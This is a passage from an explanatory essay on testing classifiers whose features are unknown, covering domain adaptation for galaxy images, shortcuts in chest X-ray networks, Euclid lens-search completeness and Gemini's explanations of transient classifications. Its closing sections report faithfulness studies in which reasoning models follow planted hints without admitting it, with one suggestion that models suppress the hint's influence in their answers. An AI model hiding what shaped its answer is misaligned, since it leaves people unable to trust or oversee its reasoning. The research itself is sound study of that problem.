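Labels for a new survey may not exist yet. Domain adaptation tries to manage without them by training a network on labelled images from the source and unlabelled images from the target. As well as penalising wrong answers on the source, it encourages the network to rely on features that both data sets share. One common penalty compares the lists of numbers into which the network converts each image:

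D = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t).

Here s and s′ are the lists of numbers for two source images, t and t′ are the lists for two target images, and k measures the similarity of two lists, from 1 if they are identical to almost 0 if they are very different. If the source and target lists have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and D is zero.

This penalty is meant to reduce the theorem's divergence term. It does nothing to check λ, because it does not depend on the target galaxies' true classes. A network that matched old spirals with new ellipticals and old ellipticals with new spirals could also bring D to zero.

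Aleksandra Ćiprijanović, a physicist at Fermilab, and her colleagues tested domain adaptation on several kinds of difference between training and test data. *DeepMerge II* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to recognise merging galaxies in simulations, then tested them on noisier simulations and on real SDSS images. *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on simulated images with the low noise of a ten-year survey and tested it on images with the noise of a one-year survey. *DeepAstroUDA* (Ćiprijanović, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) moved a classifier of nine galaxy shapes from SDSS to another survey, DECaLS.

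| Source → target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Source accuracy, adapted | Target accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mergers: clean → noisy | 85% | 58% | 87% | 79% |
| Mergers: simulated → real | 92% | 50% | 83% | 69% |
| Simulated shapes: low → high noise | 72% | 43% | 82% | 66% |
| Real shapes: SDSS → DECaLS | 77% | 43% | 82% | 79% |

Adaptation helped every time, and in the move to DECaLS it almost closed the gap. That result is imprecise, because the figures are averages over five training runs and the quoted uncertainty on the 43% is 32 points. The DECaLS images also included lenses, which the network had no label for, so some of the fall was probably unavoidable without adaptation. The adapted network did not train on DECaLS labels, but the researchers needed them to find out that it was right 79% of the time.

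The move from simulated to real mergers went worst. Half of the real images showed mergers, so guessing would score 50%. Adaptation alone raised accuracy only to 53%, and the 69% in the table also required starting from the weights of a network already trained to recognise distant simulated mergers. A network trained directly on the real images scored 96%, so the images themselves were not especially hard. But the two data sets differed in what counted as a merger. Volunteers had picked out the real mergers by eye, and most of these had two bright cores, while the simulated ones, which the researchers knew had merged, were often more settled. The simulation also contained only 44 separate mergers, which the team flipped, rotated and zoomed to make 3000 images. The entries in the lens finding challenge had also done worse on real galaxies.

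Someone who knew which features the network used might have predicted its failure on the noisy simulated mergers, of which it found only 8%. Saliency maps suggest that the network relied on a galaxy's faint outskirts to identify mergers, and noise easily hides the evidence there. The maps also showed that the network associated the outskirts with mergers and the bright centre with other galaxies in simulations, but did the reverse on real images, which would have been much harder to foresee. The researchers made these maps to explain accuracy figures they already had.

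*DeepAdversaries* also reports a failure that neither a list of recognisable features nor an ordinary test would have suggested. A program searched each image for a single pixel that, if changed, would make the network misclassify the galaxy. It succeeded on 136 of 150 galaxies for both the ordinary network and the adapted one, although the adapted network generally took more searching. Ćiprijanović and colleagues treat such pixels as a stand-in for cosmic rays, dead camera pixels and image compression errors. But cosmic rays hit pixels at random, while the program searched for a harmful one, so the experiment shows that small faults can change a galaxy's class but doesn't measure how often they will.

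### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana set included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but even 0.885 is well below 0.931.

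Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a strong clue. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one X-ray of each kind at random, the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). Ranking by hospital ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% or so, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half. This gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program that ranked X-rays by hospital without using the images. Within a single hospital, where this clue is useless, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

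A second network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from using the image alone, with more than 99.9% accuracy for both hospitals. (With data sets this easy to tell apart, ½d is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.) The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues selected new training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the hospitals it was trained on. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network's score rose on those hospitals but not in Indiana. Because they changed only the rates of pneumonia, this is strong evidence that the network had exploited the difference in rates.

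Zech and colleagues planned their study of hospital cues after comparing scores across hospitals, so here too the new data came first. But the records already contained the two pneumonia rates, and anyone could have calculated the 0.86 from them before training a network, without knowing anything about its features.

Detectors for COVID-19 soon had a similar problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, so they looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. They attribute this to how developers assembled the training data, which made shortcuts easy to learn. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team saw performance drop on new data and then looked for the shortcuts.

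However, DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a system is detecting signs of the disease, because a shortcut may work there too. In the pneumonia study, networks could also tell which department of Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray, and some departments see far more pneumonia than others. If departments at most hospitals differ in similar ways, both in their pneumonia rates and in their X-rays, a network that recognised the department would score well at those hospitals. But it would be little help to a doctor trying to tell which of two patients in the same ward had pneumonia. Any number of tests at new hospitals could miss this failure, and people would be much more likely to catch it if they knew what the network was using.

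Accuracy can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*) trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays taken up to February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out images from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic network could learn to use the same property. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists put together, but not in three collections that medical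 professionals curated. Like the sensitivity probes for lens finders, the method can find only the properties that someone thought to test.

### Identical training, different networks

The hospital predicted pneumonia in Zech's training data, so any network trained on those X-rays could improve its predictions by using it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another way to fail in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The colour and shape rules are an example, since both score equally well and chance may decide which one a network learns. Rudin's optimism about simple models also depends on there being many equally accurate models, but here that is a problem because some of them will fail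 on new data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

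Ten networks built for a medical system intended for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease, differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth.

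Because of underspecification, an explanation of one trained network may not apply to another. If astronomers worked out which features one lens finder used, they couldn't assume that a second one used them too, even if it was trained with the same code and images. They would have to examine each network or test it on the new data.

It also provides a partial warning that requires no labels. When two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on about 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. That disagreement implies an average error of at least 25%, but the actual error was 74% because the networks often made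 the same mistakes. If every copy had learned the colour rule, they would all misclassify red spirals in the same way, and no disagreement would reveal the error.

### Larger pretrained models

Developers now often adapt a large model already trained on a huge collection of images to their own task. D'Amour and colleagues included an early example called BiT, which was first trained on about 300 million images. It was much more accurate than the smaller network in the stress tests, scoring 55.5% on pixelated images and 52.0% on ObjectNet, where the smaller network scored 25.9%. Copies of BiT also agreed with each other more often.

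But they were not more predictable on every kind of image. Their standard deviation on ordinary images was 0.1 points, the same as the smaller network's. On pixelated images it was 0.8 points, compared with the smaller network's 2.4, but on images with altered contrast it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8. All 30 copies of BiT shared the same pretraining, so the experiment may understate how much such models can vary. With the language model BERT, D'Amour and colleagues ran the pretraining five times and adapted each version 20 times. The resulting models were about equally good at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

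These models are small by the standards of 2026, and the experiments don't show how much the variation has shrunk since. In medical imaging, more data does not necessarily solve shortcut learning, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which describes the problem as affecting more than one disease and more than one kind of network. The paper recommends checking the data before building a model and collecting images that are less biased and more accurately labelled.

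The kind of training data also matters. Zoobot was pretrained on Galaxy Zoo answers but still made errors like the one on image 92. The Euclid networks later improved partly because they trained on many more real lenses.

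## How working sky surveys check classifiers they cannot explain

Nobody knows which features the Euclid networks rely on, so for the November 2026 catalogue the Euclid team added checks that don't require that knowledge. The team could measure how often highly ranked galaxies turn out to be lenses. Estimating how many lenses the networks had ranked too low for anyone to look at proved much harder.

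The search started from about 900 million sources in 2,000 square degrees of sky. Cuts on brightness and compactness removed stars and very faint galaxies, which left 68 million objects.

| Stage | Examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five neural networks | 68 million objects | 220,000 chosen |
| 6,975 volunteers | those 220,000 and 50,000 random images | about 30,000 chosen |
| 67 experts | about 30,000 | 6,073 sure and 8,999 probable lenses |
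| Automated lens models | 15,072 sure and probable lenses | 7,980 successful models |
| Spectroscopy | a small fraction of the candidates | 20 with the distances of both galaxies |

The volunteers first decided whether each image showed a lens, then graded the promising ones in a second round. Objects with very high scores from the networks or the first round could go straight to the experts. Without this shortcut, small losses at each stage would have compounded. If each of three stages passes 90% of clear lenses, only 73% get through all three.

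### From scores to a shortlist

A score of 0.9 from one network can mean a much higher chance of a lens than 0.9 from another. To put the networks on a common scale, Holloway and colleagues ran a trial on 50 square degrees of sky that they had kept out of the training data. Volunteers and experts judged a sample of the objects there, which showed how the share of sure or probable lenses varied with rank in each network's list. In the main search, the team sent volunteers everything down to the rank where that share fell to about 8%.

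This calibration requires no knowledge of the networks' features. It assumes that a given rank means the same thing in the rest of the survey as in the trial area, which is reasonable here because the trial area was a random part of the survey.

Experts rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects from either of two networks, but further down the lists, a smaller share of the objects were lenses. In the main search, the networks sent about 8,500 objects straight to the experts, and 74% of these were sure or probable lenses. The team estimated that these lenses were only about 21% of all such lenses in the area. To find more, people had to sort through lists in which most objects were not lenses.

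The perfect top 1,000 is consistent with the view of Lines and colleagues that networks are still less reliable than experts at telling lenses from look-alikes, because it covers only the clearest cases. Most lenses lie among objects that the networks separate less well. The comparison also favours the experts because it uses their own grades as the standard.

In the March 2025 search, Lines and colleagues found 122 sure and 41 probable lenses in Zoobot's top 1,000, drawn from only 1.1 million objects. The trial area contained about 1.4 million objects, so it allows a fairer comparison than the full search of 2026. Vincken, Lines and colleagues (2026), in *Learning machine learning*, counted 337 sure or probable lenses in the best network's top 1,000 there. About a fifth of the lenses in the trial were duplicates from overlapping images, so perhaps 270 were separate lenses. The two searches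 used slightly different brightness limits, but the improvement is clearly real.

### What the random images show

The 50,000 random images were included to find lenses the networks had missed. Each represents about 1,360 of the 68 million objects. People found five sure lenses among them, which suggests about 6,800 in the whole set, not far above the 6,073 in the catalogue. But five is a very small number to extrapolate from, and volunteers overlook some lenses.

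For a fuller estimate, Holloway and colleagues calculated the losses at each stage separately. For the networks, the calculation is

lenses missed = (share of lenses among rejected random images) × (all images rejected) / (share of lenses that volunteers pass on).

The networks rejected 49,876 of the random images and about 60 million images in the main search. Nobody found a sure lens among the 49,876, but the networks could still have missed some. If they had rejected 3,000 sure lenses in the main search, the random sample would contain about 2.5 of them on average. Volunteers would flag roughly half of those, leaving a 29% chance that none came to light. The team therefore calculated a range for the number of missed lenses that was consistent with finding none.

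| Stage | Sure lenses lost | Sure and probable lenses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 490 (0 to 5,800) | 5,300 (400 to 21,700) |
| Volunteers, first round | 270 (30 to 1,800) | 7,100 (3,900 to 11,700) |
| Volunteers, second round | 860 (630 to 1,200) | 7,000 (6,400 to 7,800) |

These figures leave out the 250 square degrees that the team had searched earlier. Lines and colleagues estimate that, over the whole area, the search found 81% of the sure lenses that experts would have found by looking at all 68 million objects, and 43% of the sure and probable ones combined. The second round of volunteers lost so many because the experts had time to look at only 0.04% of the objects, so the threshold for passing an object to them had to be very high. The random images can't show whether the networks lost very few lenses or more than any other stage.

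Five sure lenses are also too few to show what kinds of lens the networks tend to miss. At the same rate, people would have to inspect about a million random images to find 100 sure lenses, which would allow only a rough breakdown by size and brightness. The volunteers inspected about 300,000 images of all kinds in the whole project. Testing a network purely by its results takes an enormous amount of work when the target is this rare.

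Known lenses provide another check. The search recovered 290 (96%) of the 303 that looked certain in Euclid images. The networks rejected four of the 13 missed lenses. Two of those four images had processing faults, and in the other two the lens didn't fit inside the frame. But most of the known lenses came from ground-based telescopes, which favour bright systems with large rings, so Lines and colleagues treat 96% as an upper limit for Euclid lenses in general.

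### How the five networks differ

Astronomers can describe how a network tends to rank objects without knowing why. Vincken and colleagues took 7,963 sure and probable lenses that had good physical models and looked up each network's ranking of them among the 68 million objects. They then grouped the lenses into narrow ranges of a property, such as ring size, and calculated the median rank for each group. If a network gives large rings a worse median rank than medium ones, it is more likely to leave lenses with large rings off the shortlist.

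The table combines those results with counts from the trial area, where people had identified 627 sure or probable lenses. "Lost without it" is the number of lenses that appear in that network's top 2,000 but in no other network's.

| Network | Design | Lenses in its top 2,000 | Lost without it | Lenses it tends to rank highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroVink | vision transformer | 399 | 46 | large ones, including complex or off-centre arcs |
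| OU-100 | average of eight convolutional networks | 217 | 18 | compact ones of medium brightness |
| Four-layer network | small convolutional network | 153 | 8 | compact ones of medium brightness |
| Zoobot | convolutional network trained on Galaxy Zoo | 272 | 30 | faint, distant ones and very clear arcs |
| Infrared Zoobot | two larger versions of Zoobot, one using infrared images | 422 | 51 | large, bright ones, some with redder arcs |

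(Vincken and colleagues label some of these counts as coming from the top 10,000, but they match the range given elsewhere for the top 2,000.)

AstroVink and the infrared Zoobot ranked the largest lenses highest. The other three classifiers ranked lenses lower once the Einstein radius passed about 1.5 to 2 arcseconds. Few lenses are that large, so this hardly affects the total number found, but it could exclude many of the largest ones, some of which may be whole groups of galaxies.

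The infrared Zoobot ranked bright systems higher, while the ordinary Zoobot ranked faint ones higher. OU-100 and the four-layer network did best on systems of intermediate brightness. Brightness had little effect on AstroVink's rankings.

Most of the networks ranked lenses somewhat lower if their mass was strongly elongated or if the gravity of neighbouring galaxies distorted them. All five networks ranked lens galaxies lower if their light was spread out in a disc instead of concentrated in the centre.

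Because the networks differ, they find more lenses together than any one finds alone. The best network's top 2,000 contained 422 of the 627 lenses, while the five lists together contained 569. The infrared Zoobot and AstroVink shared 317 lenses, the most of any pair. The networks also ranked the lenses quite differently. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

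Combining the five networks can't correct a weakness they all share, though. They may rank disc galaxies lower because many of the simulated lenses in their training data were built around luminous red galaxies, so adding a sixth network trained on the same images might not help. The search did find 1,060 candidate lenses in which the lens galaxy is a disc seen at a steep angle, but nobody knows how many more the networks ranked too low.

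Vincken and colleagues can only suggest reasons for most of the differences. The infrared Zoobot receives images with enhanced contrast and edges, which could make the foreground galaxy more prominent. Many of the non-lenses that only this network ranked highly are smooth, bright ellipticals, so it may be responding partly to the foreground galaxy and not just to arcs. They say this needs further testing, for example with Grad-CAM. Their method can't separate properties that occur together. Massive galaxies tend to be bright and to produce large rings, so a network that responded only to brightness would also seem to favour large lenses. A sensitivity probe, which changes one property at a time, could separate the effect of brightness from that of ring size.

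### Lenses lost to a simple rule

Simple rules can also discard lenses without anyone noticing. The catalogue cuts in the 2025 search removed every object listed by Gaia, a satellite that maps stars. This was meant to remove stars, but Gaia also detects bright, nearby galaxies. Ecker, Fabricius and colleagues (2026), in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine F*, discovered the problem after a search for galaxies with double nuclei found lenses that the main search had missed. They then searched the excluded objects and found 38 sure and 34 probable lenses, increasing the 2025 sample by more than 10%.

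When Ecker and colleagues ran Zoobot on the excluded objects, it ranked some of the missing lenses highly. The network had missed these lenses because it had never received their images. Testing it on more labelled images from the same selection could not have revealed the omission.

The Gaia rule was fully transparent, but astronomers noticed its effect only after extensive visual inspection. They could then say exactly which objects it removed and why, and the 2026 search dropped it. If a network had caused the same loss, they would have had to infer the pattern from the missing lenses and then find training images that corrected it.

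### Checking candidates with gravity and distance

The networks, volunteers and experts all judge how an image looks, while a lens model tests whether gravity could have produced it. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) C* (Nightingale, Vincken and colleagues, 2026) used a program that starts with a guess at how mass is distributed in the nearer galaxy and what shape the distant one has. The program calculates how the mass would bend the distant galaxy's light, adds the nearer galaxy's light, blurs the result as the telescope would and compares it with the photograph. It then adjusts the guess to improve the match.

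This is a demanding test because the parts of a lensed image constrain each other. If an arc on one side of a galaxy is lensed, a second image should usually appear on the other side, where the model predicts. A curved blue streak without a second image may just be a spiral arm or a neighbouring galaxy.

At least four experts inspected each completed model, and a verdict required 75% of them to agree.

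| Verdict | Sure lenses | Probable lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Successful model | 67.5% | 43.1% |
| Appears to be a lens, but the model failed | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Doubtful whether it is a lens | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| No agreement | 17.0% | 37.6% |

(The remaining candidates had several lens galaxies or several sources, which the program could not handle, or had no completed model.)

The experts rarely doubted a sure lens because of its model. Even if half of the inspectors are enough for a verdict, the doubtful share rises only to 0.4% for sure lenses and 4.8% for probable ones. This supports the original grades, but the check isn't fully independent, because people still judged the models by eye. The program also relied on a network to identify the arcs in each image, and that network builds on AstroVink, one of the five lens finders.

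Spectroscopy provides stronger evidence, but few candidates have it so far. Using data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large survey of galaxy distances, astronomers found the distances of both the foreground and background galaxies for 20 of the 24,082 sure, probable and possible lenses. Three of the 20 were graded only as possible, and for two of those the spectra are almost conclusive evidence of lensing.

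The grades can also be too high. Astronomers observed 12 candidates with another spectrograph, and in one that had been graded a sure lens, the arc seemed to be at the same distance as the galaxy. The arc would then be part of the galaxy, though the atmosphere may have blurred their light together.

A survey due to begin in late 2026 plans to measure the distances to both the lens and the source behind it for 10,000 lenses, which should show what share of the candidates in each grade are real. But spectra of catalogued candidates can only identify false positives, not lenses missing from the catalogue.

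### A catalogue that the networks helped to build

The same problem affects many of the figures for the number of lenses the networks find. To obtain more training images, the team ran early versions of the networks on 200 square degrees of sky. Experts graded the high-scoring objects and identified 701 sure and 544 probable lenses, which the team used in training the final networks. A kind of lens that the early networks ranked low would be scarce in the new training set, so the final networks might rank it low too. Holloway and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They included simulated lenses in the training data to add variety, and random images in the search to help expose any bias.

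The trial had a similar weakness. The top 10,000 objects from each of the five networks together contained 623 of the 627 known lenses, or 99%. But people had mostly looked at objects that at least one network had ranked highly, along with about 30,000 chosen at random from 1.4 million. A lens outside the top 14,000 of every network therefore had only about a 2% chance of being shown to a volunteer. If hundreds of such lenses existed, nearly all would be missing from the 627, and the networks would still appear to have found 99%.

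The study of the networks' biases has the same limitation, because it includes only catalogued lenses with successful models. It can show that AstroVink ranks a certain kind of lens higher than Zoobot does, but it can't describe lenses that all five networks ranked too low.

The random images largely avoid this circularity, since they were chosen without the networks. But experts still made the final judgement, so the estimate of 81% excludes any lens that experts would reject. In the Dark Energy Survey test, experts rejected most of the small lenses that spectroscopy had confirmed. Euclid's images are much sharper, but everyone could still miss very faint or compact arcs.

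### What the unknown selection does to the science

Before the search, forecasts suggested that about 23,000 lenses should be discoverable in this part of the sky. The team found 15,072 sure and probable ones, or 66% of the forecast. The random images imply that the search missed more than a third of the lenses. If 15,072 is 43% of what experts would have accepted, the total is about 35,000, well above the forecast.

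Lines and colleagues explain that the forecast and the search select substantially different lenses. The lenses they found have larger rings than predicted, and the distant galaxies are a little over twice as bright. The forecast assumed that astronomers would first subtract the nearer galaxy's light, exposing faint arcs close to its centre, but the search used colour images without that subtraction. Lines and colleagues call the rough agreement in numbers largely coincidental, and they expect that many small, low-contrast lenses remain to be found.

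This matters because astronomers use lenses to weigh galaxies, including their dark matter. For galaxies at given distances, the mass inside the ring is proportional to the square of the ring's radius. Suppose a region contains 1,000 lenses with a radius of 0.5 arcseconds and 1,000 with a radius of 1.5 arcseconds, so each large lens has nine times as much mass inside its ring as each small one. A search that finds 20% of the small lenses and 80% of the large ones will list 200 small and 800 large, and the average mass in that list will be 48% higher than the true average.

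Astronomers who know the selection function can correct for this:

number that exist = number found / probability of finding each one.

Here, 200/0.2 and 800/0.8 both give 1,000. Without this correction, someone using the Euclid catalogue might conclude that galaxies are more massive than the forecast assumed, when in fact the search had missed many of the smaller rings.

The simulated lenses that the team mixed in with the real images show part of the selection function for the human stages. People usually accepted fewer than 20% of the simulated lenses when the distant galaxy's light was less than about ten times the noise, and a larger ring did not make up for a faint arc.

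The simulated lenses were not run through the networks, however. Lines and colleagues explain that networks respond to simulated lenses in a fundamentally different way from real ones, so the share of simulations that a network accepts may be a poor guide to the share of real lenses it accepts. Because the networks are opaque, astronomers don't know which details of the simulations the networks are responding to. If they did, they could try to correct those details and run the test. Lines and colleagues leave measuring the networks' selection function to future research.

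The networks tend to give low ranks to lenses that are disc galaxies, which could bias studies of dark matter. A disc galaxy's visible matter lies in a flat disc, while its dark matter is thought to form a rounder halo. Lenses seen edge-on can help astronomers separate the two, and comparing disc lenses with elliptical ones shows how the share of dark matter depends on a galaxy's type. But because of the low ranks, the disc lenses that reach the catalogue may be those with unusually large or bright arcs. If so, they would not represent disc galaxies in general, and astronomers could mistake an effect of the networks' selection for a difference in dark matter.

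Astronomers can get around the problem by studying only lenses so large and clear that the search probably found nearly all of them. They have already done this with the 2025 sample to study how much mass elliptical galaxies contain relative to the light they emit. But this approach excludes most of the small and faint lenses, which Euclid is unusually good at photographing. Astronomers also have to assume that the remaining sample is nearly complete, although evidence from known lenses makes that more plausible for large, bright ones.

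An unknown selection function matters less when the aim is to find individual objects. In the Hubble Asteroid Hunter project, volunteers looked for asteroid trails in archived Hubble telescope images, and astronomers used 1,488 of the trails they found to train a classifier. The search produced 2,487 candidate trails, of which astronomers confirmed 1,701 (68%). They could check every candidate themselves, so they could reject a false alarm by looking at the image, and they didn't need to know why the classifier had picked out a trail to accept that an asteroid had made it. But to estimate from those trails how many faint asteroids exist, they would need to know how many the volunteers and the classifier had missed.

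## Asking a model to explain its own classification

Some language models now accept images and, unlike Zoobot, can answer in ordinary sentences when an astronomer asks why they chose a class. The answer may be a faithful explanation, which identifies what actually produced the classification, or only a plausible reason for it.

### Sorting real flashes from artefacts

In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain its own classifications of transients, sources that appear, vanish or change in brightness, such as exploding stars. Astronomers look for transients by subtracting an older reference image of a patch of sky from a new one. What remains in the difference image may be a real transient, but it is often an artefact, such as the streak a cosmic ray leaves on the detector. Specialised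 convolutional networks commonly distinguish the two with more than 98% accuracy.

The language model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that is now several generations old. Its written instructions were to act as an experienced astrophysicist and look for specific features. For example, a real source should be round and about 5 to 10 pixels across, and a half-white, half-black pattern in the difference image means the other two images are misaligned. For each survey, Gemini also received 15 examples, each with the three images, the right class and an explanation by expert astronomers. The examples showed it what kind of answer to give but did not change its weights.

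The candidates came from three surveys: about 3,200 from MeerLICHT and 2,000 each from ATLAS and Pan-STARRS. Precision is the share of candidates classified as real that were actually real.

| Survey | Accuracy | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS | 94.1% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| MeerLICHT | 93.4% | 98.7% | 87.7% |
| ATLAS | 91.9% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

An average accuracy of 93% from 15 examples is impressive, since the specialised networks usually need far larger training sets. Accuracy on MeerLICHT fell by about 6.9 percentage points with three examples and by 0.5 with twelve. Stoppa and colleagues say the precision and true positive rates are on a par with those of specialised networks. But a classifier with 93% accuracy makes more than three times as many errors as one with 98%.

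The gap would matter more in a working survey. The ATLAS figures imply that Gemini accepted about one artefact in ten. If nine out of ten candidates were artefacts, about half of the candidates it accepted would be false alarms.

Speed is another obstacle. The Rubin Observatory in Chile expects about 10 million alerts a night, and a large language model took several seconds per query. At three seconds each, a single copy of the model would need almost a year to process one night's alerts. Stoppa and colleagues suggest using smaller models, or having a fast convolutional network screen everything and send only the interesting or ambiguous cases to the language model. But with that screening, the language model would explain only its own classifications, and the candidates the network rejected would have no explanation.

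### What a good rating means

Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's explanations for 200 randomly chosen MeerLICHT candidates on a scale from 0 (complete hallucination) to 5 (perfectly coherent description). The average rating was above 4, and the raters agreed completely on about 120 of the 200. Explanations of correct classifications tended to get higher ratings than those of wrong ones.

That last result makes the explanations useful whether or not they are faithful. If the text describes a round source but the astronomer sees a streak, the astronomer has found a probable error without needing to know how the network works. An astronomer given only a score of 0.97 would have no description to compare with the image.

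But the astronomers were rating how well the text matched the images. Suppose Gemini had learned from its examples to call anything near a galaxy real, because supernovae occur in galaxies. It might still write that the new image shows a bright round source that is absent from the reference image. If the images did show this, the explanation would deserve a 5, but astronomers reading it would not learn that the model might also accept a cosmic ray beside a galaxy.

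The set-up also made plausible explanations easy to produce. The instructions listed the features that astronomers use, and the 15 examples showed how to cite them, so Gemini could have written a standard justification for either class, whatever had led to its choice. The instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the output format put the class before the explanation. If Gemini followed that format, the explanation could not have contributed to the choice, because language models produce text in order.

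Stoppa and colleagues also had Gemini rate its own explanations on the same scale, and it tended to give lower ratings where its classification was wrong. They reviewed the low-rated cases and added a few of them to the examples, which raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4% to about 96.7%, halving the number of errors. The ratings therefore help to locate mistakes, but they would help less if Gemini misread an image in the same way both times, because it could then give a high rating to a confident description of a source that isn't there.

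About six months later, they repeated the MeerLICHT test with five new sets of examples. Accuracy averaged 96.2% without any of the refinement, and it hardly varied between runs or sets. Google had updated the model in the meantime without changing its name. The update improved the results almost as much as the refinement had, but it also means that an astronomer who asks about an old classification may be asking a different model from the one that made it.

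### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. For sky images, the hint might be a note that a senior astronomer thinks the candidate is real. If the note changed the classification but the explanation cited only the roundness of the source, the explanation would be unfaithful because it left out the note.

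Most of the recent tests use reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the working acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

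The rate also depended on the kind of hint. It was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with a suggested answer, which an astronomer might give by accident in a leading question. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young summarises, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss many of the influences that the working mentions.

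Gemini 1.5 Pro was not a reasoning model in this sense. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than other models do, across different types of cue. This is some reason to expect that Gemini's explanations would have done worse than most of those in Young's test, but nobody can be sure without planting cues among the sky images.

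An acknowledgement rate doesn't show how often hidden influences occur, because it ignores the cases in which the model resisted the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) therefore measures both. In its terms,

share of all answers that follow the cue without admitting it = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose working records a decision to follow it. A model that follows 30% of cues and admits 70% of those has a hidden influence in 9% of its answers. One that follows only 5% and admits just 20% of them has a hidden influence in 4%, although its admission rate looks far worse.

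The stricter measure requires the working to record a decision because the usual test would pass working that notes "the user mentioned X" and then argues for X, even if it never presents the user's remark as a reason. The stricter measure still relies on the written working, so it cannot establish that the written steps produced the answer.

The usual test, which fails an explanation for not mentioning a cue, can also be too harsh. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a cue can shape the written steps without being named in them. A hint that a source is real might lead a model to examine the source's roundness more closely, and the roundness might then determine its answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the usual test counted as faithful by other measures.

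Even researchers who agree on the test may count its results differently. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the hints about agreeing with a suggested answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The differences between models in these experiments are large enough to take seriously, but I would not read much into a gap of five or ten points between two studies.

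### Reasoning that models do not write down

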